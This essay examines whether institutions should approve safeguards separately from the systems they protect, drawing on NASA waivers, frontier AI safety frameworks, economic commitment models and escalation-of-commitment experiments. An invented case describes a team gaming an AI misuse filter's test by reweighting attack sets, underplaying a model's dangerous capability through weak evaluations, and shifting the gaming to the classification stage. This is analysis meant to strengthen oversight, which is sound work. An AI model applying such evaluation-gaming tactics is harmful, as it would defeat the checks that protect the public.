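# Approving safeguards separately from approving the system they protect

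## The two approvals and the stages between them

An institution that oversees a dangerous technology must decide which safeguards a reactor, drug trial, spacecraft or AI model needs, and how well those safeguards must work. It must also decide whether anyone may develop the technology further, switch it on, sell it or release it. These two decisions can have different answers, though they are easily mistaken for one because they often come up in the same meeting. Regulators can refuse to license a reactor that has every required safety system because nobody could evacuate the town next to it. A spacecraft can fly with a known safety shortfall if an official with the authority to accept the extra risk does so.

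Some institutions deliberately approve safeguards separately from the system they protect. They specify the safeguards they want before they know how the system will perform, assign that job to people who have no say over the launch, or do both. They hope this will lead to better safety decisions, especially when a deadline is close and someone badly wants approval. That result is less certain than it may seem, because safeguards that suit one system may not suit the next, and a team that can no longer weaken the safety requirement may compromise on something else.

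### From the written requirement to the waiver

The process starts with the *safeguard standard*, a written statement of which protections a system must have and how well they must work. Next is *classification*, in which someone judges the system's risk level to determine which safeguard standard applies. For AI models, the risk level usually depends on whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that requires a stated set of safeguards. *Safeguard verification* is the check that the protections in place meet the standard. *System approval* is the decision that the system itself may go ahead. A *waiver* is a formal exception that lets a system proceed without meeting a requirement. Unlike a revision, it leaves the requirement unchanged.

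US government computer security has used a similar sequence of stages for years. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a Risk Management Framework in which an organisation categorises a system by the impact of a failure, selects controls from a catalogue, puts them in place, and assesses whether they operate as intended. A senior official then makes a "risk-based decision" to authorise the system. Because that decision is about risk and not just whether the controls work, the wording would allow the official to reject a system whose controls had all passed.

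Institutions that take waivers seriously have rules for them. Under NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), every requirement holds until someone formally grants relief, though asking for relief is normal and expected. The request must name the requirement, give reasons, and explain how the risk to the public, the crew and the mission would change. It must also give a date for compliance or state that there will be none. Where human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk, or their spokespeople, must formally agree to it. NASA also distinguishes a waiver from a *deviation*, which releases a project from a requirement before the requirement comes under configuration control, the point after which only a formal procedure can change it. The same shortfall can therefore be recorded as a deviation or a waiver, depending on when someone asked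 for relief.

### A filter, a bar and four weeks

An invented case shows how each stage can go well or badly. A company plans to release a language model in four weeks. Its policy requires a misuse filter for any model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The filter is a second program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It must block at least 95% of attacks, meaning prompts written to trick the model into helping.

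A team acting honestly would arrive at a figure like 95% by asking how much harm the attacks that get through would cause. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tries ten times gets through about 40% of the time, so the team would add a rule that closes an account after a few blocked attempts. It would also fix who writes the attacks and what counts as a block. A team gaming the standard might persuade itself that 90% is a sensible bar after a pilot test has shown the filter blocking 91%. Or it might keep the 95% but leave the set of attacks open, so that it can choose easier ones in week three. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists the practice of making risk thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a system had met them. A 95% bar without an agreed set of attacks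 is not that specific.

A dishonest team could save the most work at the classification stage, because a model below the threshold needs no filter. Honest evaluators try hard to make the model show the dangerous ability. They retrain it on relevant material, give it tools, and rewrite prompts that fail. A team that would rather not find the ability can run the usual questions once, without tools, and record a score just under the threshold, leaving the 95% figure unchanged.

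Suppose the model crosses the threshold, and testers run 1,000 attacks in week two. The filter blocks 594 of the 600 old attacks, which its builders have seen before, and 316 of the 400 new ones. That is 910 in total, or 91%, so honest testers record a fail. Suppose someone then changes the mix to 900 old attacks and 100 new ones, arguing that the test should look more like ordinary traffic. At the same block rates, the filter stops 891 old attacks and 79 new ones, or 97%, and passes even though it hasn't improved.

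In week three the decision goes to the executives responsible for the release date. An honest approver accepts the 91% result and either delays the launch or openly asks for a waiver. If the process is gamed, the filter is recorded in the minutes as one that "substantially meets" the bar, and the 91% figure is removed from the file. An honest approver might also refuse a model whose filter had passed, for example because testers had found another danger that no standard covered.

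If the company wants to go ahead at 91%, a proper waiver names the person who granted it, describes the added risk, limits the release to a few hundred vetted customers and expires on a fixed date. A gamed waiver comes from the head of product, has no expiry date and is reused for the next model. Revisions can also be proper or gamed. The company might discover that 30 of the attacks were harmless questions that the filter was right to let through. Removing them is a fair correction, and it raises the score to 910 out of 970, about 94%, which is still a fail. It would not be fair to lower the bar to 90% in week three and leave only the new version on the website.

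This pattern is called *displacement*, the movement of gaming from a locked stage to an unlocked one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the AI developer Anthropic gave pressure to do this as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. Declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive doesn't prove that anyone misclassified a model, but it is a reason for outsiders to examine the classification stage first.

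### Time, authority and record

Institutions can separate the two approvals in time by fixing the safeguard standard before anyone tests the system. This is *precommitment*, which means fixing a rule or criterion before seeing the case it will apply to. Scientists precommit through preregistration, which *The preregistration revolution* describes as defining the research questions and the analysis plan before observing the outcomes.

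Separation in authority means that different people give the two approvals. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* recount that, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent body that would own the technical requirements and every waiver to them. AI developers often separate authority only partly. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group judges the safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, according to the policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

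Separation in record means keeping separate documents that outsiders can compare. Without them, nobody outside can tell whether the other two kinds of separation are real. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* compared published papers with their registered plans and found that only four papers, 28% of the sample, had either kept to the plan or disclosed every departure from it. The papers alone would not have revealed this. The record also has to be usable. *Comparing dream to reality*, which assessed early preregistered studies, recommends a direct link to the final version of the plan and warns that vague plans leave researchers too much leeway.

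An institution can have some of these separations without the others. A psychologist who publishes a plan and then runs the study, working alone throughout, has separation in time and record but not in authority. In the invented company, an independent safety team that picks its bar after seeing the 91% has separation in authority but not in time, and it may be honest and still drift towards a number that the product can meet. A company could also have separation only in record, if it published the standard, the test and the decision for every release as separate documents but one team produced them all in the same week.

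Registered Reports have all three. In this format, reviewers approve the design, method and analysis plan before the results exist, and the journal then accepts the article in principle, committing to publish it whatever the outcome, as *How can we make sound replication decisions?* explains. Safety institutions can copy only part of this. A journal loses little by promising to publish a disappointing result, but a company that promised a release before testing the model would give up the most important decision, which is whether to release it.

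### If-then commitments

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. It usually centres on an *if-then commitment*, which Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. The "if" is a classification, the "then" is a safeguard standard, and the delay is a refusal of system approval. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what safeguards it would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual order as evaluating capabilities before adding safeguards and analysing the remaining risk afterwards. In *Common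 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and nine contained conditions for halting a release. Some frameworks also have an *escape clause*, which lets the developer relax its own requirements, for instance when rivals do not match them.

### Arguments for and against separation

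Once the product team knows that the filter blocks 91%, any discussion of where to set the bar is also a discussion of whether to ship. Setting the bar before the result is known keeps people from fitting it to the result, and having someone outside the launch team set it takes the decision away from those with the strongest reason to try. Formal models can quantify how much is lost when criteria are set late. Setting the bar early also tells engineers what to build. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy had this effect. To meet the standard it had set for chemical and biological risks, the company developed more accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous content, which are much like the filter in the example. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, and we can't observe what it would have done without one.

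The case against separate approval holds even if everyone is honest, because the right safeguards depend on the system. A filter that reads chat messages may do little about a model that writes and runs code on its own, and nobody can write a good set of attacks against abilities that do not exist yet. Anthropic left its higher safeguard levels largely undefined because it could not specify the right protections so far ahead. Its thresholds also turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky had warned in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment that many current tests and mitigations could look ill-conceived after another year or two. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes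 a similar complaint about preregistration, arguing that a strict reading can lock researchers into a faulty plan and that leaving the plan may sometimes make their conclusions more valid.

Defenders can answer that waivers and revisions exist for rules that turn out wrong, as long as each one is recorded. Another answer, from the UK government document, is that developers commit to mitigations in advance, put them in place, and then reassess the remaining risk in case the agreed measures fall short, so the early rule serves as a minimum. This works well enough for rules that prove too weak, but it doesn't help with a rule that requires something useless or impossible. The critics are probably right about such rules, because engineers working on a pointless requirement have less time for a better one.

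Looser wording would avoid this problem but create another. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects researchers' criticisms of developers' frameworks, and a prominent one is that readers can interpret the thresholds differently, which stops them from working as triggers. People writing a safeguard standard may therefore have to choose between a precise rule that could be wrong and a vague one that binds nobody. The choice is harder when the technology changes quickly, and language models change much faster than pressure vessels.

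### What would count as evidence

A high pass rate would prove little, because a company whose filters always meet the standard may have good filters or a low standard. A few years without an accident would also prove little if that kind of accident is rare.

Better evidence would come from comparing institutions with and without separate approvals, or one institution before and after adopting them, on an outcome that the people deciding do not control. Examples include whether a finding replicates, whether a drug later needs a safety warning, and whether outside attackers get past the filter. Even then, careful organisations may adopt separation because they are careful, and a simple comparison would attribute the effects of their care to the procedure. Individual cases can help if the filter failed the standard, the launch was delayed as a result, and there is a record that people who wanted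 to launch argued for it and lost.

Another check is whether approvals bunch up just before deadlines and those late approvals go wrong more often than the rest. If so, the separation failed when it was most needed. Displacement should show up at the neighbouring stages, in test scores that cluster just under a capability threshold, waivers that multiply after a standard gets stricter, and revisions made in the week before a release. If a safeguard standard stayed fixed for years while the number of waivers doubled, that would count against separation unless there were good reasons for the waivers.

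## What formal models predict

Economists have modeled policy rules, approval thresholds and research plans, mostly with central banks, drug regulators and journal editors in mind. These models can predict how people with given interests and information would behave under each arrangement, but not how often a safety team cheats in practice. They also show which assumptions each prediction depends on.

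### Why a sensible official abandons a sensible rule

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave a reason why even a capable, well-meaning official should accept a fixed rule. Other people act before the official does, and their actions depend on what they expect the official to do. Until the 1970s, the case for a rule was hard to explain because this point had been overlooked. As the economist Fischer recounted in 1988, discretion seemed better than a rule because an official who was free to choose could always adopt whatever policy the rule would have required.

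The simplest model has two periods. The official chooses policies π₁ and π₂, everyone else responds with decisions x₁ and x₂, and all agree on a measure S of how well things turn out. By period 2, x₁ has already happened, so the official picks the π₂ that maximises S with x₁ held fixed. But people chose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A plan made at the outset would therefore also count the indirect effect of π₂ on S, which is the effect of π₂ on x₁ multiplied by the effect of x₁ on S. Unless that product is zero, the best plan contains a different π₂ from the one the official would choose in period 2. This is called *time inconsistency*, because a plan that was best when the official made it is no longer best to carry out, even though nobody's goals have changed.

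One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, but it will protect any houses that go up. People know this, so they build, and the army engineers then build dams and levees.

The same problem can arise with safeguards. Suppose a company could build a misuse filter on time for $2 million. Releasing the model without it would cause $5 million of expected harm to other people, and delaying the launch to add it late would cost the company $8 million. If the filter is missing on launch day, an approver who weighs all costs equally releases the model anyway, because $5 million is less than $8 million. The company foresees this and doesn't build the filter. If a rule had required the approver to refuse any release without the filter, the company would have built it on time, and the total cost would have been $2 million instead of $5 million. The approver in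 this example is honest and makes the right choice on the day. Kydland and Prescott's case against discretion likewise did not rest on policymakers being "stupid or evil".

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) recommends simple rules, so that everyone can see when they are broken, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. It suggests, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The emergency exception looks like the weak point for a safety institution, since a team four weeks from launch can easily call its situation an emergency.

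The model shows the value of a binding rule but not how to make a rule binding. It also leaves out uncertainty, on the grounds that a plan can specify a response to each thing that might happen. Writing such a plan would be difficult for someone setting a safeguard standard for an AI model that nobody has trained yet. Precommitment also has no benefit here if the engineers would have built the filter anyway.

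### What an approver gains from a fixed threshold

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model approval of the system itself. A developer pays for research into whether a product is good or bad, and everyone sees each result as it arrives. The developer gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains if it is good, loses if it is bad, and pays nothing for the research. Both prefer to receive a given benefit sooner.

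Let q be the current probability that the product is good. If approving a good product is worth 1 to the approver and approving a bad one costs 9, the approver breaks even when q − 9(1 − q) = 0, so at q = 90%. What happens next depends on who can commit to what:

- **The developer can apply only once.** It stops testing as soon as q reaches 90%, the lowest figure the approver will accept.
- **The approver can always ask for more.** Further evidence costs the approver only time, so the threshold rises, say to 97%. The developer now faces a longer and more expensive road, and gives up sooner when early results are poor. Some of the products it drops are good.
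- **The approver fixes a threshold in advance.** The best choice lies between the other two, say at 94%.

So precommitment makes this approver more lenient. A small cut from 97% barely hurts the approver, because small changes near an optimum have little effect. The same cut leads the developer to keep testing products it would have dropped, which more than makes up for the loss. Both sides end up better off than when the approver can always ask for more.

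Once good results have come in, the approver is tempted to raise the threshold, whereas on launch day the temptation is to lower it. A developer who expects the threshold to rise will not pay for the tests. Which temptation is stronger in a real institution probably depends on who suffers from delay. An executive whose company loses revenue every week will want to lower the threshold, while a regulator whom the public blames for accidents, and hardly ever for delays, will want another study.

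A fixed threshold isn't always best, even in this model. When research is expensive enough, total welfare is higher if the developer can choose when to make its single application, because the approver ignores the developer's costs and asks for too much evidence. If the approver instead counts everyone's costs and the developer stands to earn a lot, it can be best for the approver to commit to a stricter threshold than it would set case by case, to discourage wasteful testing.

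Henry and Ottaviani also describe an extension by McClellan in which the best rule starts with a fixed threshold and gradually lowers it after bad results, to keep the developer testing, but never below the approver's break-even point. This resembles a team lowering its pass mark after a disappointing pilot, except that the approver sets the schedule, including its minimum, before seeing any results.

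Welfare in this model is the sum of two payoffs, so harm to bystanders counts only if the approver's payoff includes it. The case for developer control is therefore much weaker where an accident could kill people who had no part in the decision. The basic model also leaves out rival developers, recalls after approval, and the possibility of hiding or misreporting a result.

### Choosing the criterion after the results

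Hiding results from a team until it has chosen its pass criterion makes it much less likely that an unsafe system will pass. Suppose a team has five criteria, such as five sets of attacks with a pass mark for each. Each criterion wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the team must name one criterion in advance, an unsafe system passes 5% of the time. If the team can see all five results before choosing which one counts, the system fails only when it fails all five. That happens with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the false-pass rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though nobody has altered a result or lowered a pass mark.

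Overlap between the criteria would bring the figure down towards 5%. A regulator could also allow the choice but make each criterion stricter. If each had a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error across five independent criteria would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. This works only if the regulator knows that there were five criteria.

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models a decision-maker who receives results from an analyst, such as a drug company. The analyst can send a plan before seeing the data, and afterward reports some or all of the results. The analyst can leave results out but cannot falsify them, and the decision-maker cannot tell whether a missing result was hidden or never existed. In an example with ten estimates, each has a 50% to 90% chance of being available. When there is no real effect, a decision-maker who takes the report at face value still finds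 one close to 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Picking the best single result out of ten would give about 40%. The rest comes from the analyst's freedom to combine whichever estimates look good together.

If the decision-maker insists on seeing all ten estimates, the test detects a real effect less than 5% of the time, because some estimates are usually missing for innocent reasons. A plan works better, in which the analyst says in advance which estimates are available and must then report them all. The error rate returns to 5%, and the test finds real effects considerably more often than the best test that stays within the 5% limit without a plan. More generally, the best arrangement is to let the analyst choose any test that would keep to the 5% limit with complete data, and for the decision-maker to assume the worst about whatever the analyst fails to report. For the misuse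 filter, the developer would name the attack sets and the pass mark, and the regulator would check the error rate and count any missing set against the filter.

Kasy and Spiess find that a plan helps only if the analyst has private information and interests that differ from the decision-maker's. An analyst with the same interests can explain everything afterwards. When their interests conflict, a decision-maker without a plan cannot use the analyst's expertise. This partly answers the worry that outsiders write poor safeguard standards, because in their model the insider writes the test and the outsider only limits its error rate.

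How well a plan works depends on how much the analyst knows when writing it. In a case study with two experimental treatments, the best plan had about a 52% chance of detecting an effect when the analyst knew that both results would be available, and 32% when either might be missing. Limiting the analyst to a simple, standard test lowered these figures to 50% and 26%. A developer who can't yet tell which safety tests will be feasible is like the analyst who doesn't know whether both results will be available.

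The model leaves out reputation, the effort of writing complicated plans, and reviewers' requests for extra results. It also assumes that someone compares the report with the plan, but most of the autism papers described earlier had departed from their plans without fully disclosing it. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) takes the expense of rigorous research into account. It compares an expensive experiment that has a fixed plan with a cheap study whose author can manipulate the findings with some effort, and it favours the experiment when manipulation is easy enough.

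Kasy and Spiess argue that a person deciding alone, with steady preferences, has no reason to "cheat themselves" and so needs no plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that this depends on how the person chose the decision rule. Someone who updates a single set of beliefs will still want to follow the rule after seeing the data, but someone who chose it to limit worst-case damage may not, because the data can make that worst case look implausible. Their example is a drug agency that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that meets it. Safety standards often rest on worst cases, so even an honest approver working alone may want to depart from those standards.

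### Locking one stage and leaving another open

In the next example, the safeguard standard is locked, so nobody can change the filter's pass mark or choose the attacks afterwards. But the standard applies only to models that score at least 50 on a test of dangerous ability. This model's true mean score is 52, so it should need the filter. Its scores across runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.

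The threshold of 50 is half a standard deviation below the mean, so a single run scores below it about 31% of the time. If the team instead runs the test three times and reports the lowest score, that score is below 50 about 67% of the time, because the probability that all three runs reach 50 is 0.69³, or about 33%. This more than doubles the team's chance of avoiding the filter, with no change to the safeguard standard.

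To combine the two examples, assume that the company's filter is inadequate and that the company releases the model if either the classification test exempts it or the filter wrongly passes. The table gives the chance of release.

| Classification | Filter criterion fixed in advance | Best of five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 34% | 46% |
| Lowest of three runs | 69% | 74% |

Locking the filter criterion lowers the risk by about 12 percentage points if the classification is honest, but by only about 6 if the team is gaming it. Separation does worst when a team that used to game only the filter test finds it locked and games the classification test instead. This displacement raises the risk from 46% (top right of the table) to 69% (bottom left). Anthropic has reported an incentive of this kind in its own policy.

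The obvious repair is to set in advance the number of runs and how to combine them. For a model with a true mean of 52, an average of three runs falls below 50 about 19% of the time, and an average of nine about 7%. Using the highest of three runs lowers this to 3%, but a harmless model with a true mean of 48 would then face the full standard 67% of the time. No rule about repeat runs helps if the team tests the model badly. If the team withholds tools and the mean score drops from 52 to 48, an average of nine runs falls below 50 about 93% of the time, and more runs make the wrong answer look more certain.

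The arithmetic leaves out the chance of getting caught, which may deter some teams. It also covers only one company, and gaming can shift from one company to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one firm that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it, both of which can invest in safety. If the law sets a weak minimum for the second firm alone, the first may cut its investment and leave the second to do the legal minimum. The product can then be less safe than with no regulation. Setting minimums for both firms slightly above what they would have done without regulation can make the product safer and leave both firms better off.

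### When the safeguard's worth depends on the system

The case against separate approval starts from the observation that a safeguard's quality may vary, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most two serious incidents a year and approves systems and safeguards separately. A system passes if it would cause no more than ten incidents a year without protection. A safeguard passes if it stops at least 80% of incidents on a standard chat model, which leaves at most two out of ten.

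Without safeguards, a chat model and a coding agent would each cause ten incidents a year, so both pass. A message filter also passes. It stops 90% of incidents on the chat model but only 30% on the agent, which does most of its damage by running code. A monitor that watches what code does stops 20% on the chat model and 90% on the agent, so it fails. The regulator has therefore approved the agent with the message filter, which together cause seven incidents a year, and rejected the monitor, which would have reduced the agent's incidents to one.

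If a filter stopped the same share of incidents on every system, the number remaining each year would be H × L, where H is the yearly number without the filter and L is the share it lets through. If two incidents a year were acceptable, separate limits of 10 for H and 20% for L would never approve an unacceptable combination of system and filter. They could still reject an acceptable one. For example, a system with H = 20 would fail even if its filter stopped 95% of incidents, leaving one a year. If L varies between systems, meeting both limits no longer guarantees an acceptable number of incidents.

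*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a related problem, how well safety research carries over to later models. In the model, an AI developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and safety knowledge scales down the monthly chance of catastrophe. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A 12-month pause for safety research at the start lowers it by 60 percentage points if the knowledge protects every later model equally well, and by 44 points if the knowledge loses half its value along the way. So early safeguards can be worth having even when they transfer badly, though they are worth a good deal less.

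A defender of separation can reply that the regulator in the example wrote the wrong standard. The regulator could have required that the system and safeguard together cause no more than two incidents a year, and fixed the test in advance. That would keep the two approvals separate in time and remove the interaction problem. I think this reply answers the objection, but such a standard gives engineers less guidance about what to build. Also, nobody can verify the safeguard until the system exists, which may be close to the deadline.

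### When flexibility beats commitment

Suppose a developer can either fix the pass mark for a new model's filter in advance or let the team set it after testing. The ideal mark is expected to be around 95%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but can't be known until testing. A rule that fixes the mark at 95% typically misses the ideal by 3 points. A team that decides after testing will know the ideal mark but will set its own 2 points lower to help the launch. If the loss from a miss grows with its square, the average loss is 9 under the rule and 4 under the team, so it is better to let the team decide. If the team instead sets the mark 5 points too low, its loss is 25 and the rule is better. The two options do equally well when the team's bias equals the standard deviation of the ideal mark.

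A deadline increases the team's bias and a new technology increases the uncertainty, so frontier AI strengthens the case both for and against separate approval. Squared losses also make the team look slightly better than it should, because they weigh lenient and strict errors equally. The team's errors are always lenient, and in safety those usually do more harm.

A regulator can also write the flexibility into the rule. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a limit on the pace of development that changes as evidence about the danger arrives. They find that the limit is robust to how the firm learns, and that it is the only such robust mechanism that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator will not later want to abandon it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for quotas that loosen or tighten as the regulator becomes more or less optimistic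 about safety. But these rules depend on the regulator's evidence, which gives a developer who supplies that evidence a new way to game them.

Waiting for more information may also help less than it seems. In Gan's scenario, developing further before pausing for safety research helps noticeably only if later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting immediately.

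Gan also shows how a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe can conflict with a 12-month limit on delay to any stage of development, though both commitments are sensible. The final model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, and closing that gap takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both commitments. At half the assumed productivity, staying under the ceiling would require a 25-month delay. A regulator who had promised both would then be asked to waive one, even if everyone had acted honestly.

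Gan treats the rival that creates the deadline as a fixed limit on delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their own speeds, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what current safety work can handle. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so a firm that strictly follows its own safeguard standard can still lose its profits because the other firm didn't do the same.

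## Experiments on deciding by criteria set in advance

The formal models assume that people bend a criterion when they stand to gain. Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether people also do this when they have little to gain, and whether setting the criterion first prevents it. They usually give one group a protection, such as a fixed rule or a new decision-maker, and compare its choices with those of an unprotected group.

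### Choosing criteria before seeing the candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, ran three experiments on hiring. In one, participants assessed either a male or a female applicant for police chief, who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants changed their view of what a police chief needs, giving more weight to whichever strengths the man had. They did not think he was more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same record. When the job was professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women.

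In the last experiment, some participants had to commit to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. In that group the discrimination disappeared. The same people set and applied the criteria, so separating the two steps in time was enough to remove the discrimination, without assigning them to different people.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, describe a similar habit. Across six studies, people who judged others by their social group justified the choice with more acceptable criteria. This is independent evidence of the problem, but there is much less evidence that setting criteria in advance prevents it, which Uhlmann and Cohen tested in only one of their experiments. Their participants also had no history with the applicant, whereas a team that has spent a year building a model already favours it when setting the pass mark.

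### Staying with a losing project

Research on *escalation of commitment* comes closer to that team's position. The term refers to the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) introduced a task in which participants play a financial executive who invests in one of a company's two divisions. They learn that this division has since done worse than the other, and then divide a further sum between the two. Staw found that people who had made the first choice themselves gave the failing division more than people who had inherited the choice. The usual explanation is that they wanted to prove themselves right.

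Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a set of preregistered replications, reports partial support for Staw. The effect may well be real but depend on details of the task.

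It is also unclear what counts as escalation. Continuing with a disappointing project can be sensible, and many of the early experiments did not give participants enough information to tell whether it was. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) gave senior executives a case about a failing product launch. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that when 20 academic experts saw the financial information from that case, all of them chose to stop. Between 45% and 100% of the executives carried on, depending on the condition. In the control condition, 14 of 41 (34%) did.

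### Whose stopping rule?

Two experiments compared remedies directly. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that three worked best:

- setting minimum targets and changing policy if the project missed them
- making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker
- judging people on how they decided and not on how things turned out

The minimum target is the closest of these remedies to a safeguard standard. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists no attempt to replicate the minimum-target result. The only attempt it lists, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, tested the third remedy and did not replicate the original result. They kept their first experiment as close to the original as possible, then tried again with a stronger version of the treatment.

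Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested remedies on their executives. Giving them better information did little, as did asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch. The two most effective remedies were committing them at launch to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new decision-maker when the time came to stop or continue. The second worked marginally better, but neither reduced commitment to the level of the control condition.

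Both groups of executives committed to a rule at launch, but the rule helped only when it wasn't their own. The precommitment that worked therefore already included some separation in authority, which complicates the apparent near-tie between separation in time and separation in authority.

One reason the executives' own rules had so little effect is that some executives ignored them, according to Biyalogorsky and colleagues. Another possible reason is that people write lenient rules. Antler and Arad asked participants to commit to a rule for quitting a sequence of lotteries, with one limit on accumulated gains and another on accumulated losses. A small share consistently set the wider limit on gains, and a larger share consistently set it on losses, so that they would stop sooner when winning than when losing. Lotteries differ from product launches, and some people may just like a long shot.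 Still, a manager who preferred wider limits on losses would write a stopping rule that could let a failing product continue for a long time.

The hiring experiment seems to contradict this, since those evaluators wrote their own criteria and kept to them. They probably did so because they had nobody to favour yet, whereas the executives already believed in the product when they wrote their rules at launch. If so, writing a safeguard standard early matters less than whether the people writing it already have a preferred answer. Letting the insider write the test, as Kasy and Spiess recommend, would then also be a problem unless an outsider checks how strict it is and somebody else applies it.

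### When a new decision-maker helps

Replacing the decision-maker is common advice, but its results vary a good deal. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested it on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, using a scenario written with the firm's management. In the scenario, a division had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget pursuing a client who now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Continuing had an expected loss of $80,000, so stopping was the better choice.

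Half the participants imagined that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. The feedback described the earlier decision either as good judgement that hadn't worked out or as poor judgement and a possible disaster. The table gives the number who chose to spend the rest, leaving out five people who did not answer.

| Who authorised the spending | After reassuring feedback | After harsh feedback |
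|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A new decision-maker helped when the feedback was reassuring. When it was harsh, the original decision-makers were more cautious, although with about 30 people per group the difference between 31% and 50% could be chance. Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm which criticises poor results might do better to keep the same manager. This is hard to reconcile with Simonson and Staw's finding that a less threatening failure makes people readier to stop. The two teams probably manipulated different things. Telling someone that a bad result won't hurt them differs from telling them that their judgement was sound, which can come across as encouragement to go on.

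A new decision-maker may also already have an opinion. In the 2006 experiment, 142 participants, mostly MBA students and the rest midlevel managers, read about a company deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on launching an improved valve. One group made the launch decision and then took charge of the product. The other gave anonymous estimates while the boss decided, and spent the next two years on a different project. Everyone then learned that market share was far below forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct, and that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing. The analysis excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or presumably would have. Of the remaining 130, 68 chose to continue.

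Many of the people who had not made the first decision escalated too. Their initial opinion of the product predicted their choice, because they gave that opinion too much weight when the bad news came. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) similarly found in two experiments that people who preferred the original choice but were not responsible for it reinvested about as much as those who were responsible.

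Biyalogorsky and colleagues go further and cast doubt on personal involvement as a direct cause, but their figures are less decisive. Involvement multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before they controlled for participants' updated beliefs, and by about 2.2 afterwards. The second estimate was less precise and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), but it was hardly smaller. The data show that beliefs matter, but don't rule out a direct effect of involvement.

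A newcomer without an opinion can pick one up from the person they replace. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) asked some students to imagine the thoughts and feelings of the first investor in Staw's task, and told others to stay objective. The first group invested 0.58 standard deviations more in the failing division. In a second experiment, students who had taken a hiring manager's perspective gave larger rewards to the manager's disappointing recruit (0.59 standard deviations). In a third, economics students who had just written about working with other people invested more in a stranger's bad choice than students who had written about working alone (0.96 standard deviations). The experiments had 55, 54 and 33 participants, and two of the three results only just reached significance, so the true effects may be a good deal smaller. If they are real at all,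 a safety reviewer who shares an office with the product team may take on some of that team's commitment to the product, even if the two are formally separate.

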